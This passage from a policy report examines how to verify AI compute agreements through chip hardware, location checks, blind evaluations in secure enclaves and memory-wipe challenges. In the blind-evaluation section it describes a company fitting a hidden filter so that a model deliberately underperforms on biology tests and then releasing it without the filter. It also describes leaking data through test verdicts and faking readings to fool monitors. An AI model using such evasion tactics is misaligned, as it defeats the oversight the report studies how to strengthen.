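For strong guarantees, Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the guarantee processor in the chip's network card, through which the chip exchanges data with other chips. The processor then has direct access to the data and doesn't have to rely on the chip's reports about its work. This placement might also allow someone other than the chip maker to build the processor.

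The enclosure can be weaker if it is used to check past activity than if it is used to control future use, because it only has to show that somebody has opened it. Suppose a prover has 200,000 chips and opens the enclosures of 30,000 to run a secret job. An inspector who examines 20 enclosures at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one of the opened ones, provided that opening always leaves visible traces. To prevent prohibited use in the future, the enclosure must also permanently disable the chip when someone tries to break in. Otherwise a government could leave the agreement, open the enclosures and use the chips as it liked.

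The rules have to change as AI changes, so the guarantee processor would accept updates, but only those approved by enough parties on a fixed list. Different kinds of update could need different approvals, and an update could change who approves later ones. If two rival governments both had to sign every update, either could block one, including an urgent security fix, but if one could act alone, it could rewrite the rules for the other's chips.

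Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add such functions:

| Method | Works on existing chips | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Build it into new chips | No | Needs the manufacturer's help and years of preparation |
| Attach it to finished chips | Yes | Easier to separate from the chip it monitors |
| Change the firmware | Yes | Relies on the limited protection that the chip already has |
| Change other software | Yes | The owner can easily modify or replace it |

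The April 2025 report calls for a system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for this decade. The most secure version cannot meet that date. The report estimates that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced AI work. That makes 3.7 to 7.9 years in total, so even if manufacturers had started when the report appeared, the transition would have ended between late 2028 and early 2033.

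Attaching equipment to finished chips would be faster, but Nvidia's security features make this difficult. A device in a spare server slot could in principle read the chip's memory directly, which Nvidia supports for other purposes. Confidential computing currently blocks this access because such a device could be used to spy on the chip's data. Nvidia might have to change its design before a chip could support both confidential computing and this kind of monitoring.

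Prototypes are at an early stage. Petrie and Aarne mention one that measures a chip's power use from outside, a much simpler task than checking a computation. They list the enclosure, a trustworthy guarantee processor and the automatic checking of rules as projects for future research. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Happel for tamper-proof enclosures, which is still far from an enclosure that has withstood an intelligence service's attempts to open it.

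### Whether to start with the chips that exist

Some researchers would not wait for better hardware. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that confidential computing is "probably enough to get us started". He cites a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined used enclaves, and thinks others could use the same approach on a large scale now. For example, companies could show regulators that their training data contains no dangerous material, or give auditors deeper access to their models than they do today.

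Harack limits this to work of low or medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. He thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on current enclaves to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. For state secrets, he returns to the jointly verified data centre that he and his colleagues proposed in 2025.

Cankaya and colleagues would rather not depend on a shared trusted chip. They rely on a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues of ways to check a chip during design and manufacture, which by their account found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An attacker could alter the chemical doping of the silicon, hide a malicious circuit in a design block that the chip maker bought from another company, or swap the piece of silicon inside the finished package.

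The survey's finding applies to single techniques, and a combination might do better, such as open designs, inspectors in the factory and random dismantling of finished chips. Cankaya and colleagues accept that transparent designs and supply chains could add a layer of protection, but they don't want the system to depend on it.

The two positions are largely compatible because they concern different opponents. A company and its national regulator can both trust an American chip maker, and the company can end up in court if it breaks into its own enclaves. Two rival governments have neither advantage. But Harack's boundary between commercial and state secrets may not hold for the most capable models. Companies own the weights, yet a foreign intelligence service might want them more than most ministry documents. If governments come to regard such models as strategic assets, confidential computing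 could no longer be good enough for the models an agreement is most likely to cover.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip's location seems like a much simpler thing to verify than its workload. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from an American policy institute, considers methods based on delay the most promising. A server at a known place, or landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this takes. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

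greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2.

If a chip replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Its owner could make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but could not make the reply arrive sooner.

A slow reply to a location check proves little, since the network may be busy. A chip that isn't connected to the internet won't reply. A smuggler who extracts the signing key can use it on a small computer in Singapore to reply in place of a chip that is now in China, so location checks depend on the same keys as attestation.

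*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's CSET, still finds this the best method available, if inspectors follow up suspicious results. It concludes that the checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a manageable but not trivial cost. It also warns that the checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that little can be learned from a chip's location without context. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a strong objection to making location checks the main tool of a compute agreement, which is mostly about what chips do, but a weaker one to using them to find missing chips.

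### The Chip Security Act and the H20

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act to stop smugglers from evading the restrictions. As drafted, it would allow inspections of data centres, signed declarations by companies, or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

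The Chinese government reacted before Congress had passed a law. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a slower chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with American limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. It published no evidence of a back door, and Nvidia denied there was one.

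Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips that officials thought were likely to end up in China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes the report. The devices were in the shipments, not in the chips' circuits, but the news is unlikely to have reassured Chinese buyers.

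In December 2025 Nvidia announced the monitoring software it later named Fleet Intelligence. Customers could choose to install it, mainly to watch for faults and overheating. In the announcement, Nvidia repeated that its chips have no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors. But the software can also estimate a chip's location, partly from network delays, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains.

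The American chip industry continued to oppose compulsory tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions, so the claim rests on Foster's account alone, though Nvidia's own product makes it plausible.

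By then Nvidia was under heavy pressure over its dealings with Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that American authorities were investigating for suspected smuggling to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software would verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control office. It already covered more than 100,000 chips, or about 2.5% of the four million in Baker and colleagues' estimate of replacement costs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalties it will impose.

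In early December the bill was close to becoming law, though Congress had not yet held the final vote. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The chip measure would direct the Commerce Department to require a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad.

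### Why one side's controls are hard to share

Nobody outside Nvidia can fully check its denial about the H20, because testing cannot rule out a hidden switch, just as it cannot for the electronics in a warhead inspection. China's complaint may have been partly a bargaining tactic or a way to promote Chinese chips. But even a government that believed Nvidia would have had to consider what a future American law might make the company do.

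Later events gave that worry some basis. Software that Nvidia described as optional in December 2025 became compulsory for some foreign customers within a year. The Chip Security Act would locate chips without disabling them, but Foster plans to go further. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), he will propose a law next year requiring every advanced chip to verify a licence before it can connect. The licence issuer could then shut down chips abroad by refusing renewal. Petrie and Aarne describe similar firmware as a possible tool for agreements, with renewal depending on evidence that the owner has kept the rules. The same mechanism could serve a treaty or a blockade, depending on who controls the licences.

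The CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports the bill, responds to fears of surveillance by saying that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This gives some protection to an American cloud company but much less to a Chinese one, which would be relying on an American company to withhold information from the American government.

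CSET recommends that a BIS-approved third party run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. For a treaty, both governments would have to approve the operator, and each would presumably want its own landmarks. The checks would also have to apply in both directions, whereas current plans have foreign data centres report to Washington without American ones reporting to anyone abroad.

Export controls can also keep verification hardware out of the country where a treaty would need it. Fleet Intelligence can attest to the integrity of only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H200, the most advanced chip that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell to China, belongs to an older generation, as does the H20. A companion bill in the same defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If both bills pass, Chinese companies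 will not be able to buy the chips that this service can check.

### Finding undeclared data centres

A registry would list every advanced AI chip from the factory onwards, with its owner and location. Several proposals include parts of such a registry. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, suggests that companies notify BIS whenever they export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership. CSET wants a single organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often its owner changes. IAPS recommends combining location checks with a central registry, because a measured location is useful only if the verifier knows where the chip is supposed to be.

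The registry would have to be almost complete. The 30,000 chips in the opening example are 0.75% of four million, so a registry missing 1% could omit enough for a forbidden run. If owners scrapped 1% of their chips as broken each year without proof, inspectors would lose track of 40,000 a year, some of which might still work. Owners would therefore have to hand in broken chips or let someone watch their destruction. The registry would also omit chips sold before it began, unless inspectors counted them first.

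Chip smuggling shows how hard it is to reconstruct such records later. CSET calls the diversion of AI chips to China and other unauthorised countries indisputable, but says nobody knows the exact volume. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit, has traced smuggling routes through university purchases and Southeast Asian traders. According to Tom's Hardware, the transactions it identified between 2022 and 2025 involved Nvidia chips worth $13.4 million. At $30,000 each, that would be about 450 chips, far too few for the example's training run.

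C4ADS also linked Megaspeed to hardware purchases of $4.6 billion. At the same price per chip, that would buy about 150,000 chips, enough for five such runs. But the purchases are not evidence of smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips. So the estimate depends almost entirely on whether Megaspeed's chips are where they should be, which a public registry would have made easier to establish. Nvidia maintains that the known diversion is insignificant compared with the computing power China already has.

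Satellites and electricity records can help find the buildings that house the chips. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 30,000 chips need 42 megawatts. A site that size has a substation and large cooling equipment, and it gives off heat that an infrared camera can detect. Its owner can't easily hide these signs, but many factories and ordinary data centres look similar from above. Developers may also be able to spread training across ten sites of 4 megawatts each, which would be harder to notice.

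Satellites would therefore mostly produce a list of suspicious buildings. As with the ambiguous tremors of 1963, the governments would have to agree on how many an inspector could visit. Intelligence could shorten the list, since an engineer might talk or an intercepted order for cooling equipment might reveal a site. But someone has to follow up the leads, and in the United States that is largely the job of BIS. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes its resources as extremely constrained.

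Chinese-made chips could undermine this approach. Verifiers can hope to track chips because few companies make the best ones, and most of those cooperate with the US government. Tang and Tran (2026) find in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the decision to sell H200s to China does not appear to have slowed China's effort to replace American technology with its own. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 there, which gives Chinese companies another reason to buy domestic chips.

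Nvidia's software does not run on Chinese manufacturers' chips, and an American law cannot require those manufacturers to add location checks. If Chinese chips did offer attestation, American verifiers would be the ones who had to trust a master key held by a Chinese company. A registry would need production figures from Chinese factories. To check them, American inspectors would probably have to count chips as they left the production line, and the Chinese government would expect to do the same at the factories that supply Nvidia.

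## Blind model evaluations between companies and institutes

A few organisations have already used attestation to work together without seeing each other's secrets. In a blind evaluation, an outside body tests a company's AI model without revealing its questions to the company or seeing the model's weights. Pilots in 2024 and 2026 are the nearest thing to a working verification protocol between organisations, but they tested a model's answers and did not check how much compute anyone had used, or for what.

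An ordinary evaluation puts either the evaluator's questions or the company's weights at risk. If the evaluator sends its questions through the company's online service, the company receives them in readable form. They may then end up, even by accident, in the training data for its next model, which could score well because it was trained on them. The company could instead give the evaluator a copy of the weights, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no company that has done this for a leading model to keep a test secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect the evaluator's secrets particularly poorly.

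A compute agreement would need tests like these if it let parties release only models that pass them (subgoal 1B). The evaluator might then have even more to keep secret because, as Harack points out, a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge.

### A rehearsal with public data

The non-profit OpenMined ran the first pilot in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. They used PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for running an agreed program on data that its owners do not show each other. Each organisation kept its data on its own server, and the evaluation ran in a secure enclave with an Nvidia H100 chip on Microsoft's cloud. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

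1. Each side provides a mock version of its secret asset, with the same format but invented contents.
2. A researcher from either side writes an evaluation program, tries it out on the mock assets and submits it. The researcher attaches policies that specify what may go in, how the program may run and who gets the results.
3. Staff on both sides separately review the program and the policies.
4. The enclave attests to its software. Microsoft's and Nvidia's services check the report, and either side can check it again before giving final approval.
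5. The two servers send the real assets to the enclave over encrypted links, and the enclave runs the program.
6. The enclave sends the results to the people named in the policies, deletes what is left and shuts down.

Neither the model nor the data in the pilot was secret. GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

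OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the pilot's assets as public and says the pilot did not achieve its central goal of protecting real secrets. Harack mistakenly writes that the pilot used private data. His April 2026 recommendation to use this approach on a large scale immediately therefore had little evidence behind it.

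### Half an hour to agree

Preparing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the program and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. People spent most of the remaining 96% working out what to run and agreeing to it.

Trask and colleagues find the 71 seconds uninteresting because ordinary engineering could reduce them. They cite a slowdown of less than 5% from running a chip in enclave mode. But faster chips would not shorten the remaining 27 minutes, because people still have to understand a program before they let it handle their secrets.

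Approval time would matter much more in a compute agreement, which needs many more checks. If each of the 3,200 daily checks in Cankaya's example took 27 minutes to approve, the two sides would need more than 1,400 hours of meetings a day. Instead, they would have to approve a checking program once and then let it run on many records. This should work for recomputation, where the program stays the same for every record. But the verifier would need new approval to change a test, and perhaps also whenever the prover updated the software that the reruns have to match.

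Rivals would probably need far longer than 27 minutes. The participants in the pilot trusted each other and had nothing secret at stake. A reviewer who suspects the other side has to look for deliberately hidden faults, which takes much longer than confirming that a program does what a colleague says it does. Each organisation had also obtained internal approvals before the call. Trask and colleagues named the time this took as one measure of the burden, but they published durations only from the call.

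People on the call also said they had to deal with too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. The padlock works because users let the browser's maker decide which certificates to trust. Two rival governments would each have to write their own software for this, or find someone they both trust to write it.

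### A proprietary model and unseen questions

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first blind evaluations of a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and one of Baker's co-authors, launched AVERI in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

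AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. MLCommons says the full benchmark has over 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own unreleased prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

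The AVERI evaluation ran on one H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, in an enclave on Google's cloud. The procedure was similar to the 2024 one, except that the two sides checked the enclave's attestation before uploading anything. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the replies, and its own staff graded them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's account, dates the work to July and August. It adds that AVERI gave Google a confidential report, published no score and took no payment.

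| | 2024 pilot | Gemini evaluations, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary |
| Questions | Five rows of a public dataset | Unreleased prompts, number not published |
| Owner of the cloud | Microsoft, an outsider | Google, the model's owner |
| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |
| The model's code | Open to the reviewers | Partly hidden |
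| Time for approval and running | 28 minutes 3 seconds | Not published |

The 2026 evaluations are much better evidence, because both sides had real secrets to protect, but it is hard to judge how much work the evaluations took. Trask and colleagues report no running time, and their figure of less than 5% for the enclave's overhead comes from Nvidia's 2023 measurements. They again identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, without saying how many hours either took. OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff for their work on the project, so it evidently took some effort from all three groups.

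Google calls the model "frontier class", which seems an overstatement. According to MINT Research, Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, and it had been generally available since July 2025. A company would probably be more cautious with its best unreleased model.

### Approving code that nobody can read

In 2024 the reviewers could read all the code that ran in the enclave. AI companies usually don't want to show outsiders the software that runs their models, and evaluators may want to hide how they grade the answers. But a hidden program could copy the other side's secrets out of the enclave. Attestation would not prevent this, because it would only confirm that the hidden program was running.

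Trask and colleagues propose that a company black out parts of its code, while a tool called syft-restrict certifies that those parts use only basic operations from an agreed list, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. These operations are public, and the company's secrets lie in how it combines them. None of them can send data over a network, so the evaluator knows that the hidden code can't either. The evaluator can black out its own code in the same way.

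This could also help the verifier keep its tests secret in an audit cluster, because the prover could inspect the list of operations instead of the test. However, the verdicts could still leak the prover's data. A hidden test could report a failure whenever a particular bit of that data is 1. All the machines in the cluster would run the same test and agree on the verdict, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the trick. At 3,200 pass-or-fail verdicts a day, copying a one-terabyte model would take almost seven million years, but an encryption key could leak as quickly as through faked faults if the test could read it. The prover would have to keep such keys away from the hidden tests and limit how many verdicts they produce.

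A list of permitted operations doesn't stop the prover from cheating on the test either. Suppose an agreement bans the release of models that can help design biological weapons. A company could add a hidden filter that recognises questions about biology and makes the model answer them badly. The company would need to know only the subject of the questions in advance, and the filter would use only permitted operations. After passing the test, the company could release the model without the filter.

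To prevent this, the evaluator has to know that customers get the same model and software it tested. The procedure Trask and colleagues describe does not check this. Companies sometimes test versions they never release. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found that one company had tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and then published the best score. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta.

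Recomputation could provide the missing check. The enclave would hash the weights and software during the test, and the verifier would later rerun a random sample of customers' requests to see whether the same weights and software had produced the replies. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype of part of this, a system that runs safety benchmarks in enclaves and uses attestation to protect the integrity of the results and the secrecy of the data.

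### How far the evaluators had to trust Google

The Gemini evaluations did not fully follow the design. The software that runs the model contains Google's own versions of some operations, and replacing them with open-source ones would have been too much work for the project. As a result, the evaluators could not read all of the code or have all of it checked against the list, a limitation that AVERI knew about and accepted.

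AVERI also could not fully verify the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But nobody outside Google can reproduce the hashes, because each build uses a private signing key. A matching hash therefore shows that the enclave is running a version Google approved, but not that it was built from the published code. If anyone could reproduce the build, a single honest person who got a different hash would be enough to expose a substitution.

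Google's services also signed and checked the attestation report, so Google helped decide whether the enclave was genuine. An enclave is meant to guard against the cloud company, which in this case was also the company whose model was being tested.

Google took a much smaller risk. Its weights stayed on its own cloud, as they would have if AVERI had used the normal online service. Most of the new protection was for the evaluators' prompts, and it depended partly on Google's honesty. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This is slightly too strong, because Google could have seen them, though probably only by deliberately tampering with the system. That is still an improvement on a promise not to keep logs, which an employee can break by mistake. Accidental leaks were one of the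 main problems the project set out to solve.

Some of these weaknesses look fixable. The 2024 pilot ran on another company's cloud, and Trask and colleagues plan to revisit the hidden code and the attestation. But the United States and China would have difficulty finding a neutral host, and whichever side hosted the machine could try the physical attacks that have already exposed enclaves' signing keys.

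### From one job to a compute agreement

AVERI could accept an imperfect check because MLCommons could have written new prompts if Google had obtained the originals. MLCommons already keeps reserve prompts to replace old ones. A government whose questions reveal what it knows about weapons could not replace them so easily, and would have good reason to insist on every safeguard this check lacked.

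Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off. This hardly matters when both sides want the evaluation to succeed, but a rival hosting it could stop any test it expected to fail and blame a power cut. The two sides would therefore need a limit on interruptions, like the fault budget for an audit cluster.

The evaluations were also small. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 of the chips that AVERI used just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of enclaves connected by encrypted links. The 2024 team had already warned that the timing of messages between chips in such a cluster could reveal secrets about the model, and that this risk would need to be studied first.

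Even a perfect blind evaluation would leave most of a compute agreement unchecked, because it tests only the model the prover submits. Google did not have to show what it was using its other chips for, or that it had no more capable model elsewhere. A government that had secretly trained a forbidden model could submit a different one and pass. The verifier would still need other methods to check how the prover had trained the submitted model, what else it was running in its data centres, and whether it had any secret ones.

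### What NIST's agreement adds

The American government is also working with OpenMined. On 27 March 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, announced a joint research agreement. The two will use PySyft and later software to study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security among the possible reasons for confidentiality.

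The research is meant to inform voluntary standards and best practices. Standards might reduce the time spent on approval by letting companies and evaluators reuse standard contracts and software that others had already reviewed. The announcement gives no results or timetable. It covers the measurement of AI systems, for example how much they raise productivity, and does not mention checking how anyone uses chips.

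The American, British and Singaporean governments, which are on friendly terms with one another, have now all worked with OpenMined on confidential evaluations. New laws may give companies more reason to take part. According to MINT Research, an Illinois law will require large AI developers to commission independent audits from January 2028. A company that must admit auditors anyway has more to gain from a method that protects its weights, although a requirement for audits does not in itself mean they must be blind.

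## From test racks to a contested data centre

Two small companies have begun testing verification methods on the kind of server AI developers use. Amodo, an engineering firm in Sheffield, is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is fitting monitoring equipment to 16 H100 chips at a research institute, where a government-funded team will try to defeat it.

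Rival governments could more plausibly use Amodo's approach than Lucid's, since it doesn't rely on what an AI chip reports about itself, but nobody seems to have tried to break it yet. Lucid's equipment will face real attackers, but its first design relies partly on secure enclaves, so the verifier has to trust the chip maker.

In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton estimated in August 2026 that about 15 engineers worldwide were working full-time on verification technology, and that total spending on it so far was under £15 million, possibly as little as £5 million. Milton runs Amodo and was asking the British government to invest, and he admits to "talking our own book". Even his upper figure is probably less than the $25 million that the United States spent on the Nevada explosion of 1988.

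### Amodo's pilot

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the pilot as network taps combined with DiFR, which reruns a model's replies and accepts small differences. Milton calls it an inference verification pilot, so it does not yet cover training. He wrote in August that Amodo was still building it. Neither account gives results for the whole system, such as how often it wrongly rejects a reply.

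The company is also testing parts separately. It has compared how reliable different ways of tapping a network are, and how much delay and loss of light they cause. According to Cankaya, it is now investigating whether passive splitters work on the fastest links inside a data centre, which send 53 to 112 billion signals a second. The result will largely determine whether a quick retrofit can include the internal links.

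The choice of parts limits what such a demonstration can show. Engineers at a workshop that Cankaya attended discussed two options: network cards with their own processors, which are easier to experiment with, and FPGAs (chips whose circuits an engineer can configure), which are more secure. A demonstration with network cards could show that a tap keeps up with the traffic, but not that it would withstand an attack.

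Milton wants the UK AI Security Institute to review the pilot and try to disguise training as inference, though in August this was only a proposal. The test would be useful because the institute would gain nothing if the pilot passed.

### Proving that a memory is empty

Taps on the outside links would not reveal a secret model that stays on disks inside the building until the agreement ends. The verifier could rule this out with a memory challenge, in which the prover must fill all its memory with data the verifier chooses, leaving no room for anything else. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and times the answers. A prover that kept back 1% of its memory for a hidden file would lack the right data for 1% of the locations, so 300 questions would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

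The idea comes from engineers' efforts to clear malware from much smaller machines, cheap internet-connected devices that have no secure hardware. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, report the first experiments that compare such methods on real devices.

A prover with a hidden file can answer correctly either by fetching the missing data from another machine or by recreating it on demand. The time limit has to prevent both.

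Remote fetching is hard to detect. Cankaya says a server takes about 100 nanoseconds to read its own memory and one to two microseconds to fetch data from another server over a fast network. A timer right beside the server should be able to measure the difference, but further away, variations in network delay could hide it. He knows of no demonstration of this timing check at any point in a data-centre network.

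Amodo's *Memory Wipes* deals mainly with the second problem. Sending random data from outside would be slow, since a rack holds about 500 terabytes and a 400-gigabit link would need almost three hours to deliver them. Amodo instead sends a short seed, and the machine generates the data itself:

1. The machine hashes the seed to get a first value, then calculates each further value by hashing some of the earlier ones.
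2. It stores only those values that take a long chain of hashing to reproduce, and overwrites the others.
3. The verifier calculates a few of the stored values for itself.
4. It asks for these and rejects any answer that arrives after the time limit.

If the machine also stored values that were easy to reproduce, a cheat could delete them and recalculate them when asked. But long chains add a lot of work. To fill 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) in one piece, the machine would have to calculate 9.1 trillion values and keep 4.4 billion of them. At the speed Amodo measured on a server processor, this would take about 61 hours.

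Amodo therefore divides the memory into chunks with shorter chains, which need much less extra work. A chain only has to be too long for the processor to repeat within the time limit. With a limit of one millisecond, the processor can calculate about 40,900 hashes, and Amodo uses chains of at least 65,536. This margin is thin because a processor 1.6 times as fast could repeat the chain in time. Amodo considers one millisecond generous, though, and a stricter limit would widen the margin.

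The first complete run was on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached disk. Amodo then measured speeds on a server with H200 chips and used them to estimate that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Amodo has corrected its original results, which left out part of the requirement to keep only hard-to-reproduce values.

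Disks are much slower. Amodo's one-terabyte disk was advertised to write 4,000 megabytes a second, but its speed dropped sharply after the first 12 gibibytes, and filling it took about an hour and 35 minutes. A GB200 tray with 15 terabytes of disks could take over 24 hours. If the verifier required weekly wipes, 43 minutes each would take up 0.4% of the machine's time, and 24 hours each would take up 14%, which is more than Cankaya's limit for a whole verification system. Amodo plans to try writing to several disks at once, wiping part of the system at a time, and moving the disks out of the trays.

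The millisecond limit is also far too long, because a prover could fetch several hundred values from another server in that time. The memory of all connected machines would therefore have to be full at the same moment, or the verifier would have to disconnect each machine before wiping it. Amodo recognises this and notes that network switches have memory too.

The wiping software itself takes up memory that goes unwiped. Amodo expects to get this below one gibibyte. If every eight-chip server in a fleet of 200,000 chips kept that much, the fleet would retain about 25 terabytes, enough to hold 25 large models in pieces. A prover would have to hide the pieces inside the wiping software's space, which is hard on one machine and harder on 25,000, but the verifier still has to account for the possibility.

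Researchers are exploring wider uses of the idea. At a workshop in May 2026, Baker proposed memory challenges or proofs of erasure as a basis for checking a data centre's activity without adding hardware to it (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) examines four kinds of measurement that might show how busy a chip is, even if the verifier trusts neither the chip nor its server.

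### Lucid's testbed and its attackers

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project using two servers with eight H100 chips each. The servers are at a government-funded research institute, which has agreed to host the equipment and will keep running its ordinary jobs on them. The first version should let an outsider check where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded.

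Several devices collect the evidence. A management module starts before the rest of the server, checks its firmware and signs readings of its power use. Secure enclaves attest to the software and the model. A programmable network card and a second device limit the server's traffic and measure it without copying the contents. A separate computer in the cluster compares this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs and issues a receipt. Each receipt includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove one later without being detected.

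The institute's experts will attack the system, following a test plan that they write and Lucid doesn't see in advance. Both sides agree on publication rules before testing starts, so that failures become public too. The team will try to replace the firmware, forge attestations, falsify power readings, send data by hidden routes, overload the monitors and tamper with the hardware. None of the tests of recomputation, taps or memory wipes described so far had this independence. Where those tests included a cheat at all, the researchers who built the defence also simulated the attack.

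Under the targets Lucid has set itself, the system should detect any unauthorised move of the chips and any traffic above an agreed limit, and should estimate computing work from power use to within 10% of the true figure. Lucid must also fix every serious vulnerability that the team finds.

That last target is useful on 16 chips but too loose for a large fleet. The 200,000 chips in an earlier example do about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year. If the estimate were 10% too low on every server, it would miss 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or two and a half times the run the example agreement is supposed to catch. Random errors would largely cancel out across many servers, but a prover who knew which jobs the estimate undercounts could choose to run those.

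Amodo wrote in the summer of 2026 that Lucid Computing was already operating the testbed, while Lucid describes the project as just starting and asks readers which claims to attack first. Neither reports any results. Lucid says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips, and it can't detect undeclared chips.

Lucid also cites a progress report by Amodo. The mathematical methods have advanced a lot, but Amodo rates the security of the recomputation servers, the safe installation of taps, the reporting of results, and physical security and audits as "not on track". Attacks on recomputation have not started. Lucid hopes to have a recomputation system ready for its partners' experts to attack within the 18 months, which would combine the two companies' efforts.

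### AI inspectors

A large system would produce more evidence than people could read, so some researchers want AI models to examine it. For a demonstration called the Verifier Challenge, Hausenloy and Li gave Anthropic's model Claude a recording of a chip's power use, workload, memory, clock speed and temperature. Cankaya reports that Claude returned a verdict, a confidence level and the signals that led to the verdict. It classified jobs as training or inference and estimated the size of the model being run, but Cankaya gives no accuracy figure.

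An inspector of this kind is only as reliable as its data. The prover can try to falsify readings that come from its own chips, which is one of the attacks planned for Lucid's testbed. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, measurements from outside the chip are likely to be harder to manipulate. A prover could also change the timing of a training run to make it look like inference.

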